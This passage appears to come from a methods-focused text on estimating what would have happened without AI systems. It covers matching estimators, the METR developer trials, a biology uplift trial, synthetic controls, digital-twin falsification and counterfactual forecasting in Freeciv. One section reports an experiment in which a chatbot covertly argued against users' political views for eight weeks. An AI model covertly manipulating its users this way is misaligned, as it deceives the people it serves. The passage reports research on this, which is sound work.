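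Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that estimates from propensity score matching were highly sensitive to the variables in the score and the choice of sample. The best of their methods combined matching with difference-in-differences, which removes differences between the groups that stay constant over time, such as living in places with different wages. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that analysts have to specify a separate score for each pair of treatment and comparison groups. If so, the method can work, but its success depends on choices that analysts normally can't check against a randomized trial.

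### Agreement between methods and placebo tests

Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalyzed the data using ten methods, from simple regression to recent machine learning. With the CPS men, every method except a raw comparison of averages gave a positive effect, and several came close to $1,794. With the PSID men, the same methods gave estimates from $4 to $2,420.

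They then removed people in either group who had no close counterpart in the other. This also removed some trainees, which changed the correct answer. For the trainees who remained, the trial's estimate was a gain of $1,911 in the CPS comparison and $306 in the PSID comparison. The methods now agreed much more closely, on roughly the right answer in the CPS comparison but on a loss in the PSID comparison. The PSID estimates were too imprecise to rule out the trial's $306, but an analyst without the trial would have seen several similar negative estimates and might well have believed them.

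Agreement of this kind shows only that the methods are measuring the same difference between trainees and similar survey respondents, not that the programme caused it. Imbens and Xu checked for this with a placebo test, which applies the method to an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. They estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before these men entered it, adjusting only for 1974 earnings and personal characteristics. The true effect is zero, and the trial data gave an estimate close to that, but every method gave a large negative estimate with either survey.

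The CPS comparison therefore failed the placebo test, even though it had correctly estimated the effect on 1978 earnings. Imbens and Xu suggest that this correct estimate gave researchers false confidence in the methods, and they describe this combination of data as an outlier. For LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates are negative, although the true effect was $886.

A survey of Massachusetts lottery players, used to study how large prizes affect later earnings, also recorded earnings for six years before the win. The data pass a check on these earlier earnings, which were similar for players with larger and smaller prizes after adjustment. This makes a comparison of their later earnings much more credible.

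Imbens and Xu conclude that estimates can be highly credible when such tests support them. LaLonde's comparison group of welfare recipients calls for some caution, because it passed a check of this kind and still produced an estimate 3.5 times too high. But that check used average earnings in a single year. A group would be much less likely to match six years of earnings by accident, so a long record before the treatment is more useful than a more sophisticated method.

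For judging harm, the most troubling result is that the survey data gave an almost exactly correct average effect but misleading estimates for different kinds of people. Imbens and Xu estimated the average effect on trainees with each set of characteristics. With the trial's control group, these estimates ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. With the full CPS group, they ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, and more than a quarter were losses. An analyst who relied on the survey would have wrongly concluded that the programme lowered the expected earnings of a quarter of its participants. Removing people without close counterparts narrowed the range but did not eliminate the difference from the trial-based estimates.

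A simulator's developers could take the same test. They would receive a completed trial without its control group, predict that group's outcomes, and publish the prediction before seeing the actual results. One success would prove little, as the CPS comparison shows. A long series of trials on different subjects, including the failures, would be much better evidence.

### What trials of AI have found

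The easiest way to estimate what would have happened without an AI system is to ask its users. A trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, can be used to compare such answers with measured times. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%.

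We can restate this as an error about the baseline. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the task would have taken 119 / 0.8, or about 149 minutes, without it. The developers were experts judging work they had just done in code they knew well, yet they overestimated the time without AI by about half. A claimant's or a company's account of what would have happened without an AI system deserves at least as much suspicion as their estimates.

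Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use the internet but no language models. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The baseline was therefore a beginner with a search engine, which suits the question of what AI adds to public information.

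Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a large effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Other results suggest some benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a model they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

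Participants in both groups also reported how useful AI was or would have been. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. The trial's results don't support the control group's growing confidence, but the trial was too small to refute it. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the trial can't establish how much AI would help a beginner today. This is a common problem in studies of AI, because a model can be replaced before a careful trial of it ends.

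A trial can also be precise about the wrong treatment. Experiments on AI persuasion usually assign people to a conversation in which the AI openly tries to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is an example. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared this with a more realistic danger. They assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three conditions for eight weeks:

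- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That seems right for ordinary use, but the 0.034 figure is an average that depends on how often the topic arose. The effect could be larger for a subject that people discuss with chatbots every day.

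METR's next trial had a different problem, because people no longer want to be in the control group. The trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real savings are probably larger.

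Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 9.5 hours each and two take 1 hour each. The total falls from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If she keeps the last two out of the trial because she can't face doing them without AI, the measured total falls only from 80 hours to 76, a saving of 5%.

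METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials with fixed tasks. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI either on every task or on none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. None of these designs would show how developers would work if they had never used AI, and the same problem arises with the doctor whose judgement may have been weakened by months of AI advice.

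### When the treatment affects the control group

All these trials assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. When it does, which statisticians call interference, the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the AI.

Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, and a trial gives half of the job seekers an AI system that improves their applications. The 50 people with the system get 24 of the jobs (48%) and the 50 without it get 16 (32%), so the estimated benefit is 16 percentage points. But the system did not change the number of jobs, and if nobody had received it, 40% of each group would have found work. The system raised its users' success rate by 8 points and lowered everyone else's by 8, and the estimate includes both as benefit to the users.

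Interference can also hide a benefit. If an AI filter makes fraud so unprofitable that criminals leave town, people without the filter are safer too, and comparing the two groups will understate the filter's benefit.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured such effects for a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Then they randomly chose which individuals in each market would be offered it. Job seekers in the 0% markets show what would have happened without the programme. Comparing them with job seekers who were not offered help in the other markets measures the programme's effect on people it left out. In the example of the town, this would be 32% for those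 left out against 40% without the programme, a loss of 8 points.

After eight months, unemployed people selected for the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help. These losses were greatest where jobs were scarce and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated people. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit, although an ordinary trial in the same markets would have made it look successful.

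A simpler version, cluster randomization, assigns whole towns, schools or firms to have the treatment or not. This keeps the control group intact as long as the effects stay inside each cluster. It costs a lot of precision, because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. If each cluster has m people and the correlation between two people in the same cluster is ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger than in a trial that assigns individuals by this factor:

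1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 towns of 200 people each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The trial's 20,000 participants then provide about as much information as 1,800 people assigned individually.

Clusters that contain the effects may be harder to find for AI. Many jobs are local, but freelance programmers and translators compete online with people everywhere. If half of the towns in a country get an AI translator, translators in the other half may lose clients too. The AI would then affect the control towns, as it did the control group in the single town. Researchers would need larger clusters, and if a cluster had to include the whole society, there would be no control group.

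### When there is only one society

If an AI system changes a whole country, no part of the country can serve as a control group. Researchers can compare the country with others, but LaLonde's results suggest how badly that can go when an analyst picks the comparison by hand. The synthetic control method chooses it by a rule. It forms a weighted average of places without the treatment so that the average resembles the treated place as closely as possible beforehand. The estimate of what would have happened in year t is then:

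Y(0) in year t = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are the outcomes of the n comparison places in that year. The weights w₁ to wₙ are never negative and add up to 1, and they stay fixed once the treatment begins.

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, applied this method to a 1988 California law that raised the cigarette tax and funded anti-smoking campaigns. They excluded states that had introduced similar measures, which left 38. The weighted average of these states that best matched California was about one third Utah, with smaller shares of Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. Cigarette sales in this synthetic California closely matched real sales until the law took effect. By 2000, real sales were about 26 packs per person a year lower than in the synthetic California.

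The usual standard error doesn't apply to a single state, so Abadie and colleagues used placebo tests. They pretended that each of the other 38 states had passed the law, built a synthetic version of each, and measured the gap between the real and synthetic states after 1988 relative to the gap before. California's relative gap was the largest of the 39. If the law had no effect and California were no different from the other states, it would have had a 1 in 39 chance (2.6%) of ranking first. The number of comparison places limits how strong this evidence can be. With only ten comparison countries, the lowest possible probability is 1 in 11, or 9%.

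Another placebo test changes the date of the event. In a 2015 study, the same researchers built a synthetic West Germany from other rich countries and estimated that reunification in 1990 had reduced its output per person. By 2003, output per person was about 12% higher in the synthetic country than in the real one. They then pretended that reunification had happened in 1975. Output per person in the real and synthetic countries stayed close together until 1990, as it should have if the method works.

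A synthetic control could help to estimate what happened when one country banned an AI system or adopted it much earlier than others. It cannot estimate what a society without AI would be like, because people in almost every country now use AI. Suppose AI has raised unemployment by 3 percentage points in a country that relies on it heavily and by 2 points in all the countries available for comparison. A synthetic control would put the effect at 1 point, and placebo tests would not reveal the missing 2 points. A placebo test that sets the adoption date earlier uses years when none of the countries had AI, and one that compares countries with one another cannot detect a change that all of them share.

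## Testing a simulator with data from the world as it is

Most developers of simulators have no randomized trial to check them against, but they often have plenty of records of what people did and what happened next. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, which first appeared in 2023, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) conclude that such records can prove a simulator wrong, but cannot prove it right without further assumptions. They use "digital twin" to mean any simulator that predicts how a real process, such as a patient's body or a car, would respond to chosen actions.

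Such a simulator takes a starting state and a sequence of actions, and returns one possible course of events. Running it many times gives a distribution. Cornish and colleagues call the simulator interventionally correct if, for almost every starting state and sequence of actions, this distribution matches what real cases would show if somebody imposed those actions on them. A doctor could safely use such a simulator to choose treatments. But the standard covers only the distribution of results under each sequence of actions, so a simulator that meets it can still be wrong about how many people a treatment harms.

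### Why a good match proves little

Cornish and colleagues imagine a fleet of cars in which hard braking works well with new brake pads but causes a skid with old ones. The drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard when they are old, but the records don't include the age of the pads.

Suppose drivers brake hard in 60% of emergencies, always on new pads, with an average result of 0.7 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (a safe stop). In the other 40%, the pads are old, and hard braking would have averaged 0.2. If every driver braked hard, the average would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, so a simulator that predicts 0.5 is correct. But a developer who compares it with the records will see an average of 0.7 for hard braking, and will prefer a simulator that wrongly predicts 0.7 for the whole fleet.

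The 0.2 appears nowhere in the records. If hard braking on old pads would have averaged 0.9 instead, the records would be the same, but the correct prediction would be 0.78. Cornish and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. Whenever a different action was taken in some cases, at least two possible worlds produce the same records but respond differently to the action being simulated. A simulator can be correct in only one of them, and we could not tell from even unlimited records which world is real.

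The usual solution is to assume unconfoundedness, also called no unmeasured confounding, as Dehejia and Wahba did. A randomized trial guarantees that this assumption holds. It also holds if the recorded state completely determines what happens next, as in some engineering problems. In other settings it is doubtful, and LaLonde's comparisons with survey data show how large the resulting errors can be.

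### What the records can rule out

An analyst can refute a simulator by showing that a statement that must be true if the simulator is correct is in fact false. The economist Charles Manski published bounds in 1990 that supply such statements. In the example, drivers braked hard in 60% of cases, with an average result of 0.7, so these cases contribute 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the average for everyone. The results of hard braking in the other 40% are unknown, but each must lie between 0 and 1, so the average if everyone had braked hard must lie between 0.42 and 0.82.

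- Lowest possible average: 0.42 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42
- Highest possible average: 0.42 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82

A simulator that predicts 0.9 is wrong, whatever reasons the drivers had for their choices. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 are both consistent with the data, although at most one of them can be right.

The bounds are 0.4 apart because 40% of drivers did something else, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the gap. If nobody ever took the action, the bounds are 0 and 1. The bounds are often this wide for the baseline without an AI system, because once everyone uses the system, new records cannot refute any prediction about how people would fare without it.

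Because the number of records is limited, Cornish and colleagues allow a margin of error around both the bound and the simulator's average, and reject the simulator only if the gap between the two exceeds the margins combined. For a single test at the 5% level, with outcomes between 0 and 1, each margin is √(ln 40 / (2n)), where n is the number of records for the bound and the number of simulator runs for the average. Rejecting a prediction of 0.9 when the upper bound is 0.82 then takes roughly 1,150 records and as many runs. If this were one of 1,442 tests, correcting for multiple testing could raise this to about 3,400 of each.

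Medical treatment usually involves several decisions, and few patients get exactly the same sequence, so Manski's bounds become very wide. Cornish and colleagues can often narrow them by asking about patients who reach a particular condition during treatment. Suppose 90 of 100 patients get a first dose of a drug. Afterwards 40 of the 90 have low blood pressure, and doctors give 36 of these a second dose. They also give a second dose to four of the 50 with normal pressure.

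Of the 100 patients, 40 got both doses, so for patients in general the bounds on the effect of two doses span 60% of the scale. To bound how patients with low pressure after the first dose would do with a second, the analyst has to count the 40 who had low pressure and also the ten who never got a first dose, since they might have had low pressure after it. Of these 50 patients, 36 got both doses, so the bounds span only 28% of the scale. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on their bounds without adding assumptions.

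### The sepsis study

Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body for medical training and research. They compared it with a US hospital's records of 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records cover each patient's first four hours in intensive care. Every hour, doctors chose one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

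The researchers used 583 of the patients to decide which predictions to test, and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. They ran Pulse 26,115 times, starting from real patients' data. Each test concerned one measurement, such as sodium in the blood, at a given hour, after a given sequence of treatments, in a given group of patients. For each of the 721 such combinations, they tested two hypotheses, that Pulse's average was not below the lower bound and that it was not above the upper one. They rejected 85 of the 1,442 hypotheses, using a correction that keeps the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. A less cautious way of calculating the margins gave 281 rejections. With Manski's original bounds, they rejected only 22 of 690.

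| Measurement | Can Pulse start from the patient's own value? | Hypotheses | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | no | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in the blood | no | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in the blood | no | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | no | 86 | 10 |
| Systolic blood pressure | yes | 154 | 2 |
| Heart rate | yes | 162 | 0 |
| Respiration rate | yes | 172 | 0 |

For each measurement, the errors were consistently in one direction. Pulse's figures were too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. Developers can learn from this what to fix, and doctors can learn which outputs to distrust. One possible cause is that Pulse gives every patient the same default starting values for most measurements. All but two of the 85 rejections were for measurements with these defaults.

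Pulse may still simulate heart rate incorrectly despite the lack of rejections, because the bounds may have been too wide to reveal an error. The researchers also limited extreme values before averaging, replacing any above the 80th percentile of comparable patients' values with the 80th percentile, and any below the 20th with the 20th. This kept the bounds narrow enough to be useful, but it means a simulator could badly misjudge how often patients reach dangerous levels and still pass. Anyone using the method for a harm judgement should choose an outcome that captures the danger, such as death.

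Comparing Pulse's predictions directly with the records would have led to different conclusions. In one case, its bicarbonate levels were close to those of patients who had received the same treatments, yet they fell outside the bounds. In another, they were further from the records but within the bounds. This can happen because the bounds depend on the share of patients who got the treatment. If 95% did, with an average outcome of 0.3, the upper bound is 0.335, and a prediction of 0.36 is wrong. If only 30% did, with the same average, the upper bound is 0.79, and even a prediction of 0.6 may be right.

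### From the observed side to the unobserved side

Laudy argues that the records can be used to support a simulator as well as to refute it. If a simulator reproduces the outcomes that people had under the conditions they actually experienced, Laudy considers its predictions for the other condition more credible, because the same mechanism generates both sets of predictions. Laudy sees no reason to expect a mechanism that is accurate where anyone can check it to behave differently elsewhere, but admits that it could do so without any visible sign.

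The extrapolation penalty, δ, measures that failure. If the simulated and real distributions differ by at most ε on the observed side, they differ by at most ε + δ on the unobserved side.

Suppose every student in a country uses an AI tutor, and their scores average 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator reproduces the distribution of scores with ε = 0.03 and predicts an average of 0.70 without the tutor. The 0.60 comes from real data, so only the 0.70 can be wrong, and its error is at most 0.03 + δ. We can therefore safely conclude that the tutor lowers scores only if δ is below 0.07, which we cannot establish from data on students who all have the tutor.

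Laudy suggests three ways to look for a large penalty:

- If some people are in each condition, measure the simulator's error separately for both groups.
- If there is a trial, compare the simulated effect with the measured one. A simulator that matches each group's outcomes but misses the trial's effect is extrapolating badly.
- Give the simulator two conditions that should have the same results, such as two identical placebos, and see whether its accuracy differs between them.

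Only the third is possible when everyone has the tutor, and passing it would say little about schools without one.

The measured error ε can also be misleading. A simulator that predicts 0.7 for hard braking matches the cars whose drivers braked hard, so its measured error could be zero even though the correct fleet average is 0.5. Laudy's method replaces the assumption of no unmeasured confounding with assumptions about the simulator. But unless conditions were assigned at random or the records include everything that influenced people's choices, the penalty also has to cover differences between the people who chose each condition.

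Laudy's full procedure has five levels. The first three compare simulated and real outcomes for the whole population, for subgroups, and for individuals. The fourth checks simulated effects against a trial, and the fifth tests how much the results depend on assumptions nobody can verify. Passing the first four levels doesn't show how many people a treatment harms. In an example from Laudy, two simulators that would both pass those levels give 13% and 39% as the share of people harmed. According to Laudy, as of April 2026 no simulator based on a language model had gone through the whole procedure for a specific causal question.

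### Relying on a mechanism, and waiting for practice to change

Knowing how a process works can fill some of the gap. Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, studies this using simulated patients on a weight-loss drug, for whom the correct answers are known. The question is how much weight they would have lost by week 78 if they had stopped the drug at week 26. About a tenth of the patients lost a lot of weight early and had no side effects, and none of them stopped at week 26, so the records alone do not narrow the range of possible outcomes for them.

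For the other patients, the correct figure was a loss of 4.03% of body weight. Four simulators that Cao fitted to the same records were off by 0.06 to 1.37 percentage points. Combining each simulator with a model of who stops the drug brought all four within about 0.04 points of the correct figure. This correction assumes no unmeasured confounding, and the records must include some patients who stopped the drug.

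For the patients who never stopped, Cao uses equations for how the body gains and loses weight, and considers different limits on how far the truth could depart from them. Each limit gives a range of answers. The data ruled out the exact equations and the smallest limits. Without further knowledge of which patient characteristics matter, the remaining ranges were 2.2 to 3.0 points wide and nearly always contained the correct answer of 5.67%. A statistical extrapolation that didn't use the equations gave a single number about half a point too low, with no indication that it was unreliable.

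Sometimes practice changes, and people start doing what nobody like them did before. A drug shortage might force patients to stop taking a drug they would otherwise have continued, and analysts could then check earlier predictions about them. Cao shows that such a back-test gives only a minimum for the model's error, so even if the prediction succeeds, the model could still be wrong about patients who continue during the shortage. The test also assumes that patients respond to stopping the same way in both periods.

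An outage or a local ban could provide only a weak back-test for a simulator of life without an AI system, because people keep the habits they formed while using the system.

### A plausibility check for human digital twins

A court or regulator needs some way to combine all this evidence. Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, proposed one for medicine in October 2026. It draws on patient data, simulations and clinical knowledge, and has six steps:

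1. State the claim in advance, including the patients, treatments, outcome and time span, and what would count against it.
2. Check that the simulator reproduces what happened to patients under the treatment they received.
3. Compare its prediction for the other treatment with evidence that suits the claim, such as a trial or a set of bounds.
4. Search for contradictions, such as a predicted effect where there should be none.
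5. Find out whether the supporting evidence shares data, assumptions or experts.
6. Report Pass, Fail or Indeterminate.

A claim fails if it fails any mandatory check. If no check fails but at least one remains unresolved, the verdict is Indeterminate. A Pass means only that the available evidence supports the claim under the stated assumptions.

The verdict applies to a single claim, not to the whole simulator. In an example from Farzi and colleagues, a simulator predicts how statins affect dementia. Its claim about the average difference in risk over five years might pass, while the claim that a particular patient would have avoided dementia remains Indeterminate. Judging each claim separately would be sensible for AI too, because companies and claimants both have reason to present evidence about an average as if it settled an individual case.

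The fifth step would also catch a common weakness, in which a company tunes a simulator on its own usage logs, checks it against the same logs, and then asks experts who formed their views from those logs. The company then has one piece of evidence, not three. The second step needs more care. The correct simulator of the car fleet predicts 0.5 for hard braking, but the cars whose drivers braked hard averaged 0.7, so evaluators who didn't ask why those drivers braked hard would wrongly reject the simulator.

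Farzi and colleagues propose the check but have not yet measured how often it passes a wrong simulator or fails a correct one. They suggest measuring this on simulated patients, for whom researchers would know the right answers.

### A society with one recorded history

The test of Pulse used thousands of patients, whom Cornish and colleagues treat as independent examples of the same process. A society has only one history, and with a single record the margin of error in their test is 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test could never reject anything. Counting each year as a separate record would not help, because each year depends on the one before. Their definition of correctness is also hard to apply to a society, because it refers to the distribution of outcomes over repeated cases and a society's history cannot be repeated.

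A single observed history can still be evidence against a simulator that makes precise predictions. For example, if 99% of a simulator's runs under the policies a country actually adopted put unemployment between 4% and 6%, and the real figure is 9%, the simulator is probably wrong. But a simulator with vaguer predictions would pass, and so would one whose developers had adjusted it until it reproduced the 9%. The comparison also tests only the simulator's account of the world with AI.

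*A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems* (2013) similarly argues that reproducing a one-off event in a simulation justifies no strong conclusion unless researchers know the starting conditions in great detail and the simulation produces the event only under those conditions. Researchers know some of the starting conditions for the arrival of AI well, such as employment by occupation, but they know much less about what firms were planning.

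Testing is also harder when two quantities influence each other. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, construct two models of such a pair. Suppose the quantities are people's use of AI companions and their loneliness, both in standardized units, and that in the records each extra unit of use goes with 0.5 units more loneliness.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
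| Effect of one unit of use on loneliness | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Effect of one unit of loneliness on use | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| Extra loneliness per unit of use in the records | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models reproduce the variation in each quantity and the correlation between them. But if a regulator reduced everyone's use by one unit, loneliness would fall twice as much in the second model as in the first. Experiments that changed use directly would distinguish these two models. For more complicated systems, Dadgostari and Nazemi show that two models can predict the same results for every experiment in a finite set and still predict different outcomes for the counterfactual in question. Researchers then have to justify assumptions about the system's structure, such as which quantities can influence which.

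Developers can still test parts of a social simulator, such as how individuals respond to advice or how shops set prices, against many cases. But these tests take place in a society that already has AI, where a student who gives up her chatbot still has classmates who use theirs and teachers who set assignments with chatbots in mind.

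## Scoring counterfactual forecasts in simulated worlds that can be rerun

Researchers can test the people and language models that make claims about what would have happened without AI. They ask these forecasters how a change would have affected an artificial world, then rerun that world with the change. Nobody can rerun a real society's history to check such claims directly, but developers can restore software to a saved state, so the rule that a unit goes through each mechanism only once doesn't apply to it.

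### The FOCUS programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called FOCUS to find accurate ways of reasoning about counterfactuals. Intelligence analysts reason this way whenever they draw lessons from a failure. For example, "We would have seen this coming if we had checked our assumptions" is a claim about a world that nobody observed. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had examined how often such claims are right. To score them, IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

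Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which four teams competed. One team had 30 "superforecasters", who had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in earlier tournaments about world events. Students of intelligence analysis were the control group, and two research companies supplied the other two teams. Over a year, the superforecasters answered 100 questions about four simulations, including a pandemic and Civilization V, a strategy game about building empires.

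Forecasters read a report on a game of Civilization V in which the computer played every side, then predicted how the game would have gone if something had been different. In one game, the Inca were by far the strongest power by turn 500, and the forecasters had to predict whether this would still have been true if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers reran the simulation many times to measure how much the river affected the Inca's chances.

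The superforecasters could also simulate 50 games themselves. Ezra Karger, then a PhD student in economics, used these to work out how large a civilization's population usually was by turn 150. Each game had six players, so he had 300 examples before he read anything about the Inca. The team then discussed the effect of losing the river. One suggestion was that it might help the Inca, because their rivals would attack bigger threats first. Judgements about harm often depend on this kind of reaction by others.

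Widmer, Summerville and colleagues tested ways to combine forecasts in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. They had teams of three answer 18 questions about one of five simulations. The best method included each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final ones, and improved the team's score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to members who were more accurate about factual outcomes worsened the score by 0.0019. Such small differences could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that people who are more accurate about factual outcomes are also better at counterfactuals.

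McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, describe another team's method, which has five stages from gathering information to making the forecast. They developed five versions for five sets of challenges and present this as evidence of flexibility. It also suggests that a method may need adapting to each new world, which would be difficult where nobody can check the answers.

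### Saving a game, changing it and playing on

Karger later helped to build a test of the same kind for language models. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Their test of an intervention works as follows:

1. The computer plays a game up to turn 60 and saves it.
2. The forecaster gets a report on the position and the game's history. One such report has about 300 lines of text and six maps.
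3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing.
4. The forecaster learns of the change and gives probabilities for events 30 to 210 turns later.
5. The computer continues the changed game, and the researchers score the forecasts against the result.

In one game, a civilization called Komi had 19 cities and 261 gold at turn 60. A typical question was whether it would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Lee and colleagues tried two interventions. One switched a civilization's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury, enough to nearly triple Komi's.

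The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On questions without an intervention, the average scores of nine models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is worse than always answering 50%. The models made almost no mistakes when asked about the position at turn 60, so misreading the reports doesn't explain the forecasting errors. Much stronger models have come out since.

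Lee and colleagues measured how well each model used the information about a change by scoring two of its forecasts against the changed game, one made without that information and one with it. The information improved all nine models' average scores, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A better score doesn't show that a model estimated the effect accurately. Suppose the model raises its forecast from 30% to 50% when it is told of the change, and the event happens. Its score improves from 0.49 to 0.25. But if the change actually raised the probability from 30% to 90%, the forecast rose by only a third of the true effect.

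Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo control on a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, to test whether the wording of a conditional question alone could change its forecasts.

| Condition in the question | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.169 |
| A condition that changes nothing | 0.165 |
| The civilization becomes a republic | 0.360 |

The placebo hardly affected the score, so the model was probably responding to the change of government itself. But its forecasts for the changed game were much worse than answering 50% every time. This is compatible with the other models' improvements, because the change may have made the game harder to predict, and forecasts that ignored it may have been even worse. The poor forecasts are still a bad sign for harm judgements, which need accurate predictions for both worlds. Laudy's extrapolation penalty is an extra error of this kind, and researchers can measure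 it in a simulated world.

The models also seem to underestimate how badly things can go. Lee and colleagues cite a companion analysis in which a model estimated a level that a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. By turns 240 to 270, about half of the treasuries had fallen below that level.

Lee and colleagues describe their interventions as demonstrations, not a full benchmark. They also warn that Freeciv is a simplified world with fixed rules and rule-based opponents, so forecasting skill may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. A Freeciv opponent cannot lobby to change the rules, for example, or hide its plans because it expects an investigation. The comparison with people is also weak, because ten people answered 24 questions and their combined forecasts were no better than assigning equal probability to each possible answer.

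### What a rerun settles

Loading a saved game restores the position, but what happens next also depends on random draws. Rerunning it with the same draws and no changes reproduces the original game. If researchers change one thing and keep the draws, they learn what would have happened in that particular game. If they use new draws, they get one of many games that could have followed the change, and repeating this gives a distribution of outcomes.

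Suppose the Inca win 60% of reruns with the river and 45% without it, using fresh random draws each time. The river then raises their chance of winning by 15 percentage points. In the original game, they had the river and won. The probability that they would have lost without it could be anywhere between 25% and 92% given these two win rates, which limit the answer in the same way as the two survival rates in a medical trial. Rerunning the original game without the river but with the same draws would show whether they would have lost.

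That rerun settles a joint claim, which no experiment on a patient can do. But as with Buffalo and colleagues' disease models, reusing the seed isn't enough. The programmers also have to decide which events in the two games share a random draw. In a simulated world, they can at least state this choice before anyone makes a forecast.

The question about the Inca concerned a single game, but the researchers answered it with chances over many reruns. ForecastBench-Sim continues each changed game only once, and the forecaster never sees how the original game ended. It therefore tests predictions of what will happen if somebody acts, which Bareinboim and colleagues would classify as doing. A test of imagining would show the forecaster the whole original game and ask how it would have ended with a different government from turn 60. Rerunning the game from that turn with matched draws would give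 the answer.

A single continuation is a noisy test of a probability forecast. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will have an average squared error of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest continuing each game many times with different seeds and comparing the forecast with how often the event happens. With 100 continuations, the average squared error would be about 0.002 for the 70% forecast and 0.042 for the 50% forecast.

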